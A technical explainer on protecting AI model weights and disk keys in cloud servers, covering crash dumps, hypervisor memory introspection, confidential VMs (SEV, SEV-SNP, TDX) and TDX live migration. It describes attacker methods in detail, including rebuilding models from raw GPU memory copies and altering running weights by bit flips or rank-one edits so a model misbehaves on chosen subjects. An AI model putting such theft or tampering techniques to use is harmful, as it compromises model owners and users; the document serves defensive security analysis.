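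A crash on the host can also capture a guest's memory in a dump. A KVM guest's memory is held by a host process running QEMU, which emulates the guest's devices. If QEMU crashes, the dump of that process could contain all of the guest's memory. libvirt's *Capturing core dumps for QEMU* says that libvirt disables these dumps by default. Even when an administrator enables them, they leave out the guest's memory unless a further setting includes it. With that setting on, a dump can reach hundreds of gigabytes. Red Hat's *Creating Dump Files* describes a script that extracts the guest's memory from the QEMU dump.

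Azure collects dumps of its hosts automatically. *Kernel Dump based Online Repair* (vaybhav_shaw, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes a system that dumps the host's kernel when a customer's virtual machine has trouble, while the host keeps running. An agent uploads the dump to a service that analyzes it to find the cause. Microsoft doesn't specify whether these dumps include any guest memory, which is seldom needed to diagnose a host's kernel.

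When a hypervisor crashes, the protection it enforced can end. *Hyper-V* (Rathor, 2025), a set of changes that a Microsoft engineer proposed for Linux, deals with servers where Linux manages the machine on top of Microsoft's hypervisor. The hypervisor normally locks its own memory so that Linux can't read it. After a crash, the new code switches virtualization off and then collects memory as it would on an ordinary machine, so the dump includes the hypervisor's memory.

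Only the GPU program dump captures HBM directly. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* states that these dumps are off by default but, when enabled, include all the memory the driver can access unless the user excludes some of it. A user can also enable a named pipe, a kind of file through which programs pass data, and trigger a dump by writing to it. Environment settings present when CUDA starts override the program's later calls, so whoever launches the program, such as a container provider, can turn dumps on even if the program later tries to turn them off.

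*CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025), a guide from the team behind the inference software vLLM, recommends saving dumps to persistent storage because many programs run in containers that disappear after a failure. This is sensible for debugging, but a full dump would then remain after the container is gone, on storage that other people may be able to read.

### How far the comparison with weights holds

A typical private signing key is less than 2 KB and fits in a couple of network packets. The 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model are tens of millions of times larger, so a dump containing them is much harder to overlook. It takes up a noticeable share of a disk, and sending it over a one-gigabit connection takes almost 19 minutes.

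Weights are also easier to recognise than a key. A credential scanner looks for known formats, and a key in raw memory may lack the text header that marks it in a file. Microsoft admitted in its correction that its scanners had limitations. A scanner for weights could look for gigabytes of 16-bit numbers of similar magnitude, which few other programs produce.

Many full dumps of a large model never finish. You calls a full GPU dump impractical for large-model inference because it would take up hundreds of gigabytes. The disk may fill up, or a size limit may cut the file short. A partial dump can still be valuable. Suppose a limit stops the dump of the 70-billion-parameter model at 50 GB. If the model has 80 layers of equal size, each takes 1.75 GB, and the file could hold 28 of them. A thief couldn't run the model with only those layers, but servers running the same model have the same weights,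 so dumps from other servers could fill some of the gaps. This would work best if each GPU holds a different part of the model and the dumps come from different GPUs.

The disk encryption key is the secret in a model server that most resembles Microsoft's signing key. It is usually 32 or 64 bytes long, so it can survive in a crash dump too small to hold even one layer of the model, and nobody would notice it from the file's size. As with a stolen snapshot, the thief also needs a copy of the encrypted disk. Changing the key afterward doesn't protect copies of the disk made before the change.

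Stolen weights are harder to trace than Microsoft's key was, because a thief can run them on their own machines and leave no log entries for the owner to find. Storm-0558 had to connect to Microsoft's servers to use the key, and it left log entries there. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alert rule. Microsoft then invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, and the group went back to phishing.

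### Removing secrets from dumps

Redaction removes known secrets from a dump, as the system writes it or afterward. It works only if the software can locate every copy. Weights may be in a staging buffer as well as in their final place, and a disk key may be in several kernel structures. Linux lets a program exclude regions of its memory from its process dumps, which suits weights because they occupy a few large blocks. The exclusion doesn't apply to dumps that the hypervisor takes. Excluding the weights also means engineers can't use the dump to check whether faulty memory had corrupted them.

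Kdump uses a tool called makedumpfile to filter out whole categories of memory. ManKier's copy of the manual, *makedumpfile*, lists five filtering levels, which administrators can add together. Red Hat's *Supported kdump filtering levels* presents them mainly as a way to make the dump file smaller.

| Level | Pages left out | Weights they could hold | What engineers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pages full of zeros | None | Almost nothing |
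| 2 | Cache pages not marked private | Weight files that the system has read | Evidence of corrupted file data |
| 4 | All cache pages | The same, including private cache pages | The same, for all cached files |
| 8 | Programs' own data | Staging buffers and layers kept in host memory | What each program was doing |
| 16 | Free pages | Remnants from programs that have ended | Traces of code that used memory after releasing it |

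Level 31 applies all five. An administrator can also give a list such as "11,31", in which case the tool first tries level 11 (1 + 2 + 8), which keeps free pages and some of the cache. If the disk fills up or the file passes a size limit, the tool starts again at level 31. On a GPU server with more than a terabyte of host memory, the last remnants of the weights may therefore be left out of the dump only because the disk filled up.

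Even level 31 keeps the kernel's own data, which engineers need to explain a kernel crash. Linux's standard disk encryption keeps its key in that data. A dump at level 31 should contain no weights from ordinary program memory or the page cache, but it may still contain the key to the disk that stores them.

Level 8 also normally keeps KVM guests' memory out of a dump of the host's kernel, because the host treats that memory as ordinary process memory. The operator loses little useful data, since it is looking for faults in its own software.

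A filtered crash dump can still help engineers debug a GPU program. *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* gives the example of a GPU routine stuck in an endless loop. The dump excluded every kind of GPU memory, and the driver wrote 0 bytes of global memory, the part of HBM where a program keeps its weights. The debugger still identified the routine and the exact line of source code where it was stuck. Such a dump is much less useful when the fault depends on the data, for example when one bad value in a large array leads to an error much later. The engineer then has to reproduce the fault, preferably with a model that isn't secret.

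If dumps are turned off, the file is never created. You's advice is to leave GPU dumps off in production anyway, because they slow the GPU down, and to turn them on only once engineers can reproduce an error reliably. That doesn't help with a fault that appears once in several weeks of training. As a compromise, NVIDIA offers a setting that logs the error's details without writing a dump.

Giving up dumps can lengthen an operator's outages. In one of vaybhav_shaw's examples, a customer can't stop a virtual machine and every attempted repair fails. Azure could take up to 26 minutes to decide to move the customer's work to another host. With automatic kernel dumps, Microsoft aims to identify the fault within 3 minutes.

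On an ordinary virtual machine, the customer can filter or disable process dumps, kdump and GPU program dumps, because all three run inside the guest. The customer can't filter or disable the hypervisor's dump. By default, libvirt leaves guest memory out of the dump when QEMU crashes, but an administrator who runs `virsh dump` gets the memory anyway.

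## Reading a live guest from the hypervisor

A hypervisor can also read a guest's memory while the guest runs, without moving the guest or saving its memory to a file, which is called memory introspection. Operators use it mainly to find malware, because an intruder inside a guest can switch off a scanner that runs there but can't easily reach one in the hypervisor.

### Google's malware scanner

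Google builds a scanner of this kind, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, into its cloud's hypervisor. According to Google Cloud, the service scans a guest's memory as soon as the customer creates the guest and every 30 minutes after that. It doesn't pause the guest, use the guest's processor time or need software inside it.

The memory scans look for cryptocurrency miners and kernel-mode rootkits (malware that alters the operating system's kernel, often to hide). To find miners, the service compares hashes (short fingerprints) of memory pages with those of known mining programs, and searches for patterns such as the constants that mining calculations use. It also considers program names, each program's CPU use and the processor's performance counters. To find rootkits, it compares hashes of the kernel's code and read-only data with the expected values. A separate scan looks for malicious files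 on a temporary copy of the guest's disk.

Google introduced the service as an option for customers on the Premium tier of its security product. The scans are now on by default for that tier, though customers can turn them off. Google says that automated systems process the data and analyse only what they need to detect threats. These commitments limit how Google uses its access, which it keeps even when a customer turns the service off.

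The scanner doesn't need to look for weights, and the inputs that Google lists all come from the CPU and host memory, not from HBM. It doesn't cover guests on Arm processors, including Google's A4X machines, which use Arm-based NVIDIA CPUs. It can't scan confidential VMs either, because their memory is encrypted, so customers who choose them give up this protection against malware. In its launch announcement, *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, Google Cloud also promised never to process memory from confidential VMs.

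### The semantic gap

To the hypervisor, a guest's memory is a set of numbered pages of bytes. A malware scanner needs information about processes and files, which exist only as data structures that the guest's kernel maintains. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap.

To list a guest's processes, for example, a tool must determine which kernel the guest is running, where that version stores its process list and how it lays out each entry. It then follows pointers from one entry to the next, translating each address through the guest's page tables. A kernel update can move a field and make the tool misread everything after it. Google's service first infers the type of operating system, and its rootkit detection works only on Linux.

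Malware can also falsify the structures that the tool reads. A rootkit can remove its process from the kernel's process list while the process keeps running. But the process still needs processor time, so it has to appear in the scheduler's run queue. Google's service reports any process that is in the queue but missing from the list.

### What the gap means for weights

Someone stealing weights can ignore most of this, because they need the numbers in the right order but don't need to know which process owns them.

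Weights are easy to recognise by their volume and regular layout. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 96 matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, three in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, each matrix takes up exactly 112 MiB. The common file formats for weights are public, and the files typically begin with a header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor (an array of numbers, such as one of these matrices). This header will also be in the page cache if the file is.

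The order of the weights is harder to recover from host memory. Linux usually keeps cached files in 4 KB pages that needn't be adjacent, and 140 GB of weights fill about 34 million of them. The guest's kernel has data structures that record which page holds which part of the file, so a tool that can read them can look up the order. Linux's source code is public, and malware scanners already read such structures. The semantic gap therefore makes the thief's tool harder to write but doesn't keep the weights secret.

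HBM is divided into fewer, larger pages, typically 2 MB each, and the software that runs models tends to store each tensor in consecutive pages, so someone who copies HBM may not need the guest kernel's records.

### CloakLM

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CLOAKLM* that raw bytes from HBM are enough to rebuild a model, and offer software that scrambles the memory layout. They assume that the guest, the hypervisor and the GPU drivers on the server running the model can be trusted. Their attacker is elsewhere in the data centre and might control another host or virtual machine, another customer's GPU on the same fast links, or a device plugged into the PCIe bus. Any of these gives the attacker raw memory or bus traffic, but not the page tables or the software's records of where each tensor is.

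One of the attacks that Jain and colleagues defend against, TunnelS, uses a modified NVIDIA driver to copy HBM over PCIe capacity that the model isn't using. They assume that the attacker runs this driver on an untrusted host that takes no part in serving the model.

They argue that the attacker doesn't need the missing records because serving software uses memory predictably. vLLM and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, reserve long stretches of GPU memory and fill them with the model's layers in order. The weights stay in place for as long as the server runs. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring physical pages backed 91 percent of the virtual address ranges.

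To test the argument, Jain and colleagues copied GPU memory with the TunnelS technique, grouped neighbouring pages into segments, and tried the segments in different orders until the model gave a known output for a known input. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture. They could rebuild models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. The full Llama 3.1 8B has 16 GB of weights and a 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB, so the experiment supports the argument only for small models. But trial and error is crude, and a thief who already has the copy can spend much longer than eight hours on it.

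CloakLM adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM. When a model loads, CloakLM places the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer reveal their sequence. It also spreads each tensor over 2 MB physical pages scattered across HBM, and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. The model's code needs no changes because its virtual addresses still lead to the right data. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless reads and writes, which leaves an intruder less bandwidth for copying.

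| Measurement | Ordinary software | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Address ranges on neighbouring pages, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.41% | 2.38% |
| Address ranges on neighbouring pages, Qwen 3 14B | 95.57% | 1.57% |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about 8 hours | 11 GB | 64 MB at most |
| Accuracy of a classifier rebuilt from bus traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

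A 64 MB model fills about 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32!, or roughly 2.6 × 10^35, different orders. That is too many to try, but a cleverer attacker could use the pages' contents to narrow them down. The bytes inside each page are still in order, and pages from the same matrix may share statistical patterns. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, many of its pages will closely resemble the public model's. Jain and colleagues tested the defence against only two earlier attacks. They accept that determined attackers may find a way around it, and aim to make theft harder rather than impossible.

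The other two results are weaker. The bus-traffic test used recorded transfers instead of real snooping hardware. It also rebuilt only a small classifier with two possible answers, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The slower copying is only a delay, and eight minutes is short for a server that may run for weeks.

CloakLM adds delay mainly at start-up. Filling the PCIe link added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model, a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 80 seconds longer to load. Shuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in ordinary operation, and performance stayed stable with one reshuffle every 1,500 iterations. If an iteration takes 30 milliseconds, 1,500 of them take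 45 seconds, so a 1.5-second interruption would still add about 3 percent to the running time.

An attacker who can also see the address mapping can undo the scrambling by putting the pages back in order. Jain and colleagues say that such an attacker can defeat any defence that relies only on software rearranging memory. The hypervisor of an ordinary guest can see the mapping because it can read the GPU driver's records in host memory. It may also be able to read the original weight files in the page cache, which CloakLM doesn't scramble. Even an outsider may get the mapping, because the GPU's page tables can be in HBM, and a complete copy of HBM would then include them.

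### Changing the weights

An ordinary host can read and write both HBM and a guest's memory, so an attacker who controls the host can alter the weights as well as steal them. A saboteur may need to change only a few weights but has to find them while the model is running, whereas a thief needs nearly all of them but can copy them first and work out their order later.

The effect depends on which copy the saboteur changes. Once an inference server has loaded its weights into HBM, changing the copy in host memory has no effect unless the server loads that copy again. A change in HBM can affect the next answer, but disappears when the server restarts and reloads the weights from disk. In mixed-precision training, the program regenerates the 16-bit weights from the 32-bit master copy after every step, so it soon overwrites a change to the 16-bit weights. A change to the master copy carries over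 into later steps and saved checkpoints.

*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping one bit in GPU memory. Their attack, GPUHammer, disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing others nearby, so it didn't need control of the host. A host with write access could change the bit directly. One bit can matter this much because some of the bits in a floating-point number set its scale. In the common 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311.

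An owner would soon notice a model that gets almost everything wrong, but a saboteur can also change its answers selectively. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, ran an attack in which a malicious Python module rewrites weights in GPU memory. The attack uses Rank-One Model Editing, which replaces one weight matrix W with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are vectors. For an input x, the matrix's output changes by u(v·x). If v·x is close to zero for most inputs, the model answers most questions as before and goes wrong only on the chosen subject. This attack came from inside the serving software. A host could make the same change, but would first have to find the matrix.

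The security company Eclypsium warned in October 2026 that a subtle change to a running model could make it write less secure code, for example by weakening the checks on security certificates. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the machine that runs the model, including its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target. Checking the weight file before loading it doesn't prevent this, because a component with enough privileges can alter the weights afterward. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). NVIDIA responded that strong memory-access protections block such attacks, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). But on an ordinary rented server, many of those protections stop other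 customers, not the host.

A guest could keep checking its weights while the model runs. An H100 can read all 80 GB of its HBM in about 24 milliseconds, so an occasional checksum would take little time. But a host that can change the weights can also change the checking program or the checksum it compares against. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that traces every GPU routine back to the Python code that launched it. A host that writes to HBM over PCIe launches no routine in the guest, so the sensor would have nothing to trace.

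## Google Cloud's confidential VMs and the operator functions they remove

A confidential VM blocks the host from a guest's private memory, so the operator loses several maintenance functions. Google Cloud offers confidential VMs based on AMD SEV, its successor SEV-SNP, and Intel TDX, which restrict the host to different degrees.

### SEV, SEV-SNP and TDX

All three encrypt a guest's private memory with a key that host software can't obtain. But under SEV, the host still fills in the second-level page tables, and the processor doesn't check the entries. The host can therefore remap a guest's pages, restore their old contents or silently corrupt them, as AMD (2022) told hypervisor developers.

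Remapping can expose plaintext. Suppose a guest runs a web server that is about to send out a public file. The host changes the page table so that the address of one of the file's pages points to a physical page holding weights. The processor decrypts that page because the guest is reading it, and the server sends 4 KB of weights to whoever requested the file. Stealing a whole model this way would be slow, but the host could get a disk key from a single page.

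Plain SEV also lets the host read the guest's CPU registers whenever the guest pauses so the host can handle an event. A disk key passes through those registers while the guest encrypts or decrypts a block. The SEV-ES extension protects the registers, and SEV-SNP includes that extension.

SEV-SNP still lets the host control the second-level page tables, but its reverse map table, which records who owns each physical page, ties each page to a single guest address, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*. In the web server example, the physical page belongs to the address where the guest put its weights. When the guest tries to reach that page through the file's address, the addresses don't match and the processor refuses the access.

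Under TDX, the host must request changes to the page tables of private memory from the TDX module, software signed by Intel that checks each request and makes the change. The module runs in a special processor mode, and software can use the keys for private memory only in that mode, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

| | SEV | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
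| Host reads private memory | Gets ciphertext | Gets ciphertext | Gets neither plaintext nor ciphertext |
| Host writes to private memory | Guest may not notice | Processor blocks the write | Processor detects the change |
| Who sets page mappings | Host, unchecked | Host, checked by the processor | TDX module, at the host's request |
| Registers of a paused guest | Readable without SEV-ES | Encrypted | Protected by the TDX module |

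Memory encryption alone doesn't make a guest confidential. According to AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*, AWS always encrypts memory on servers with newer AMD, Intel and Arm processors, even for customers who don't turn on SEV-SNP. This helps protect data if someone steals the memory chips. But if the processor uses one key for the whole server, it decrypts memory for the hypervisor as well as for the guest.

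### Dumps and memory inspection

A host that inspects or dumps a confidential VM can still read the pages that the guest shares with it. The weights, the page cache and the disk key are in private pages, which the host can copy only as ciphertext under SEV and SEV-SNP, and can't copy at all under TDX. A hypervisor dump of the guest is therefore useless both for stealing the weights and for diagnosing why the guest failed.

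According to Microsoft's *Azure confidential virtual machines FAQ*, Azure has no procedure for giving its employees access to a confidential VM, even if the customer authorises it, and can't produce a host memory dump of one. The FAQ says some kinds of recovery and support are therefore unavailable.

Kdump, which saves memory after a Linux crash, runs inside the guest, where the processor decrypts memory as usual, so encryption alone doesn't prevent it from writing a readable file. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists kdump as unsupported under SEV-SNP and TDX, but lists no such limit for SEV. Google doesn't explain why. One likely difficulty is that kdump's second kernel takes over memory from the first and has to handle its division into private and shared pages correctly.

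Google tells these customers to use the guest's console logs instead. The logs contain text such as the kernel's last error messages, so they won't hold a model's weights. But the guest writes them to a virtual device that the host provides, so the operator can read them.

Programs inside a confidential VM can still write process dumps, which contain plaintext. If the guest saves them to a disk that the operator can decrypt, the operator can read any weights in them.

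### The debug attribute

TDX has a debug attribute that lets developers debug a confidential VM from the host. When it is on, the host can read the guest's private memory and registers in plaintext through the TDX module. Intel's reference tables list CR0, a register that controls basic processor settings, as inaccessible to the host in production but readable and writable in debug mode.

Host software creates the virtual machine, so a dishonest operator can turn on the debug attribute. The guest then starts from the same files and has the same code hash as in production. The operating system may also still boot. Shutemov (2023) changed Linux so that, in a debug guest, it only warns about a setting that would normally stop it from booting, which gives developers more useful error reports.

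If the customer's key server checks only the code hash, it will send the disk key even to a guest in debug mode, which the host can read. The attestation report therefore includes the debug setting, according to Intel's white paper on TDX. The setting is bit 0 of the guest's attributes, and the key server must reject any report in which that bit is 1. The host chooses the setting when it creates the guest and can't change it afterward, so it can't turn debugging on after the guest passes the check.

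The TDX module also has a debug version, which Intel marks with a separate bit, and the key server should reject that version too. AMD's confidential VMs have a similar debug setting in their launch policy, which SEV-SNP includes in its attestation report.

### Why copying the memory isn't enough

An ordinary live migration or memory snapshot copies the guest's memory as it is. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik's *Secure Live Migration of Encrypted VMs* explains that this fails with a confidential VM because the copied ciphertext won't decrypt in a new place and the destination doesn't have the key. Software or firmware that the customer trusts has to decrypt the memory and re-encrypt it for the destination.

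On AMD servers, firmware on the small security processor can move a confidential VM's memory, but very slowly. Chen, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *CPC*, measured 1.92 MB per second for taking memory out of one guest and 1.86 MB per second for putting it into another. Moving a confidential VM with 2 GB of memory took 2,026 seconds, compared with 1.02 seconds for an ordinary VM. Both ends were on the same machine, so one security processor did both jobs. Even between separate machines, moving 140 GB of weights would take about 21 hours. Guests migrating at the same time also have to share the security processor.

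Chen and colleagues propose running the migration code inside the guest, on its own virtual processor. The host decides when that processor runs but can't read the code's memory or change what it does. On a server with SEV-SNP, their prototype exported memory more than 340 times as fast as the firmware and finished the test migration 138 times as fast. At that speed, exporting 140 GB would take under four minutes. The customer has to trust this code, because it handles the weights in plaintext. A customer who accepted the code from the operator without checking it would lose much of the protection.

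AMD and Intel have also planned trusted components to help with migration. *Supporting Live Migration of Confidential VMs in KVM* (Gupta and Lendacky, 2023) describes AMD's plan to use a service in the guest's own context and Intel's plan to use a separate trust domain. AMD's design can also cover snapshots. According to enclaive, a company that sells confidential-computing software, an SEV-SNP migration agent can store a paused guest's state for a long time and restart it on the same machine or another. Chen and colleagues found no usable snapshot implementation for Intel's TDX in 2024.

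Confidential VMs don't affect disk-only snapshots, which still expose the weights to anyone who has the disk key.

### Google's table

As of October 2026, Google supports live migration for only two of its types of confidential VM.

| Machine type | Technology | GPU | Live migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2D | SEV | None | Yes |
| C3D | SEV | None | Yes |
| C2D, C4D | SEV | None | No |
| N2D | SEV-SNP | None | No |
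| C3, C4 | TDX | None | No |
| A3 High | TDX | One NVIDIA H100 | No |
| G4 | SEV | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | No |

Encryption can't explain why only some of these machines can migrate. The C2D and N2D machines use the same generation of AMD processor and SEV technology, yet only the N2D machines can migrate. According to Google Cloud's release notes, C3D machines gained SEV in September 2024 and live migration in April 2026. Their memory was encrypted throughout, so Google must have added the missing support outside the encryption itself. Google also requires an operating system image made for SEV migration, which suggests that the guest operating system has to take part in the process.

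Encryption stops the host from making a readable copy, whatever the operator's policy. "Not supported" means only that Google doesn't currently offer migration for that machine, and Google could add it later, as it did for C3D. A customer who wants to prevent migration entirely has to check the guest's attested settings, because the product table can change.

Google can't live-migrate GPU machines, whether ordinary or confidential, so a customer who switches to a confidential one doesn't lose live migration. Adding SEV migration to the G4, for example, wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't transfer the GPU's state.

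The G4 also has weaker protection for its host memory than the A3 High. Google launched it as a preview in June 2026 with plain SEV, which lacks the page-mapping checks of SEV-SNP and TDX. But Google Cloud lists the G4 in 36 zones, compared with three for the confidential A3 High. A customer who chooses the G4 for its availability gets confidential GPU mode, but the weights pass through a guest VM whose memory pages the host can remap.

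When Google services a host, it stops the confidential VMs that can't migrate and restarts them afterward. According to Google Cloud, the notice ranges from none to seven days, depending on the technology. Google says that a confidential VM's boot time grows in proportion to its memory, and that TDX guests with more memory also take longer to shut down. Customers can't reserve capacity in advance for SEV-SNP or TDX guests, including the confidential A3 High. Google also doesn't allow TPUs in confidential VMs, and it doesn't allow customers to cluster its confidential GPU machines.

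### Azure and AWS

Microsoft has announced live migration for confidential VMs on Azure, but it is unclear whether customers can use it yet. Microsoft presented Confidential Live Migration, which it built with Intel for four TDX series, at its Build conference in June 2026 (Schwiger, 2026, *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud*). Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* describes a process much like ordinary pre-copy, differing mainly in that the destination must pass attestation before the transfer starts and the final switch works in only one direction.

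In the same month, however, Microsoft's specifications for DCesv6, one of the four series, listed live migration as "Not Supported". The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still described it as a future feature, to be demonstrated live in a session on 23 June. In November, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* listed new features for all four series, some generally available and some in preview, but didn't mention live migration. Customers should probably treat it as announced but not yet generally available. Microsoft lists live migration as unsupported for its SEV-SNP machines in the ECasv6 series.

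AWS offers SEV-SNP on some sizes of three machine families, M6a, C6a and R6a, none of which has a GPU. On servers that several customers share, AWS gives 14 days' notice of maintenance, and the customer must stop or restart the guest to move it to a new host. AWS doesn't let these guests hibernate, which would save their memory to disk before they stop. On shared servers, SEV-SNP adds 10 percent to the normal hourly rate.

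An encrypted guest can read its own memory, so it could in principle hibernate to an encrypted disk, but AWS doesn't offer this. Azure similarly doesn't support its own backup service on confidential VMs. A customer can still back up the model by having the guest encrypt a copy and upload it.

### What the host still controls and sees

The host can still shut down a confidential VM at any time, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* excludes availability from SEV-SNP's protections. Stopping the VM doesn't reveal the model's weights, but it forces the customer to load them again through memory that the host can read.

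Ordinary disk controllers and network cards can't access private memory, so the guest exchanges data with them through shared pages called bounce buffers. When the guest loads a 70-billion-parameter model from disk, all 140 GB passes through these buffers. The host can read only ciphertext there if the guest decrypts the disk itself, but if the operator's storage service decrypts it, the host can read the entire model, in file order, under any of the three technologies.

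Customers therefore have to check every disk that might hold weights. According to Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs*, these VMs can have a temporary disk that holds the swap file, and the host may be able to read that disk unless the customer turns on a separate encryption feature. For attached data disks, Microsoft used to recommend that customers set up encryption inside the guest. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Extending confidential computing protection to your data disks* introduced a feature that sets up this encryption and releases the key only after attestation.

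In November, Microsoft also demonstrated a way to avoid bounce buffers. The guest first checks the network device by attestation, and the device can then exchange data directly with private memory at up to 400 gigabits per second. This removes a copying step that slows the guest down, but the customer has to trust the device as well as the CPU.

Encryption hides the contents of disk and network traffic but not its size or timing. If a guest reads 140 GB every time it starts, the operator can guess that it runs a model with about 70 billion 16-bit parameters. The host can also return an old copy of an encrypted disk. Ordinary disk encryption doesn't detect this because the old blocks still decrypt correctly. The guest may then start with software whose flaws its owner has already fixed. Reshetova and Bilbao include data freshness among the things a misbehaving host can attack.

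They also warn about everything else the host sends the guest, such as the time, interrupts and replies from virtual devices. If a driver in the guest mishandles a malformed reply, the host may be able to run its own code there and read the weights in plaintext.

The host can also learn which parts of memory a guest uses by watching page faults or the processor's cache. AMD doesn't claim that SEV-SNP prevents this. Performance counters are also unprotected, according to a copy of AMD's threat list hosted on Rust Digger, and could let a host recognise what kind of program is running.

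These patterns matter less for weights than for many other secrets. A dense model reads all its weights in much the same order for every word, so the pattern may reveal the model's structure but not the weights themselves. In a mixture-of-experts model that runs on the CPU, the choice of experts depends on the text, so the host might learn something about users' prompts. The disk key is at more risk if the guest's encryption software reads memory at positions that depend on the key. Modern software usually avoids this by using the processor's built-in encryption instructions.

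## Live migration of a confidential VM under Intel TDX

Under TDX, a host can't migrate a guest on its own because it can't read the guest's private memory. The host still chooses when to move the guest, finds memory for it on the destination server and sends the data across the network. The TDX module on each server encrypts and decrypts that data. A small confidential VM on each server, called a migration TD, checks that the other server is acceptable and passes on the keys.

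Intel added live migration in version 1.5 of the TDX module. Researchers from Microsoft, and later from Google, examined it with Intel. Both teams found flaws that could give a host access to a customer's secrets, and Intel has fixed them.

### The protocol

Intel (2025) sets out the migration protocol in a public specification. A typical migration goes as follows:

1. When the host creates the customer's guest, it marks the guest as migratable and binds a migration TD to it. The guest's attestation report then shows a "migratable" bit and a hash that identifies the migration TD. The host can postpone the binding, but it must commit to the migration TD's hash before the guest starts.
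2. To begin a move, the destination host creates an empty guest and binds its own migration TD to it. The two migration TDs check each other by attestation and set up an encrypted connection.
3. Each migration TD compares the other server with its migration policy, a set of rules about which hardware and software versions are acceptable.
4. The TDX module on each server generates a random 256-bit session key to encrypt what it sends. The migration TDs exchange these keys, and each one gives its own module the key from the other side for decryption.
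5. The source module exports the guest's fixed settings and then its memory in encrypted bundles. The host sends them to the destination, where the other module decrypts and imports them. The guest keeps running, and the source module exports pages again if they change, as in ordinary pre-copy.
6. The source host pauses the guest. The module exports the state of the guest's virtual processors and any pages that have changed since their last export.
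7. The source module issues a "start token", a message that confirms the guest has stopped for good on the source. The destination module checks the token and allows the guest to run there.

The guest plays no active part in the migration and normally can't detect it. The host copies the guest's shared pages in the ordinary way, because it can already read them.

The key that encrypts the guest's memory never leaves the source server. The source module reads each page as plaintext inside the processor and encrypts it with the session key. The destination module decrypts the page and writes it to memory under a new memory key. If the guest has 140 GB of weights in its main memory, both hosts handle all of them, but only as ciphertext.

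The modules encrypt with AES-256-GCM, which also attaches a 128-bit code to each bundle so the receiver can detect any change. This method is secure only if the sender never uses the same starting value twice with one key. The TDX module builds each 96-bit starting value from a 64-bit counter, a 16-bit number for the data stream and 16 zero bits. It advances the counter every time it encrypts, even if it then discards the result. Exporting 140 GB one 4 KB page at a time would use about 34 million of the counter's 2^64 values.

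### Old pages and duplicate guests

The host can't read or alter the bundles, but it decides which ones to deliver. If a guest cancelled a stolen password during the migration, and the host could deliver the memory page from before the change but drop the later version, the password would work again on the destination.

To prevent this, the modules divide the copying into periods called epochs and send each page at most once per epoch. At the end of an epoch, the source module issues a token with the total number of bundles it has sent. The destination module accepts the token only after receiving all of them, and then rejects any bundle from an earlier epoch. The source module also counts the pages that have changed since they were exported, and issues the start token only when that count is zero.

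The start token also ensures that only one copy of the guest can run. Two copies would have the same keys and the same record of past events, and a dishonest host could exploit having both. For example, if the guest allowed five guesses at a password, the host could make five guesses on each copy.

Before the source module issues the start token, the source host can cancel the migration and let the guest continue on the source. Afterward, the source module will not run the guest unless it receives an "abort token" from the destination module, confirming that the guest will not run on the destination. The destination module can no longer issue an abort token once it has committed to running the guest.

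Under this rule, the source can't resume the guest if the destination server loses power after the source has issued the start token but before the destination commits, because no abort token can arrive. The source still holds all of the guest's memory, but the customer would have to start a new guest and load the weights again. With ordinary pre-copy, the operator could resume the source copy.

Intel's protocol requires both servers to be running during a migration. It doesn't support saving a guest as a snapshot for later use, which Intel says would need further security measures. Intel suggests that a guest could instead save and restore its own memory.

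The protocol also doesn't move the contents of a GPU. TDX Connect, a newer Intel feature, lets a guest give trusted devices direct access to its private memory, but the host must detach those devices before pausing the guest. The protocol can therefore migrate a model that runs on the CPU, but not one held in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Why the customer has to trust the migration TD

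A migration TD handles the session keys but not the weights, and in the example launch commands for Intel's version it gets only 32 MB of memory. The host carries all the encrypted data. If a migration TD gave the host the source module's key, the host could record a migration and decrypt the guest's entire private memory, including the weights, the page cache and the disk key. The host wouldn't have to wait for planned maintenance, because it controls when a migration starts, and the destination can be the same physical server.

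A faulty migration TD can also break the one-copy rule. Intel warns that the migration TD must never send the same session key to more than one peer, because the same guest could then migrate to two destinations. The migration TD must request a new key from the module each time.

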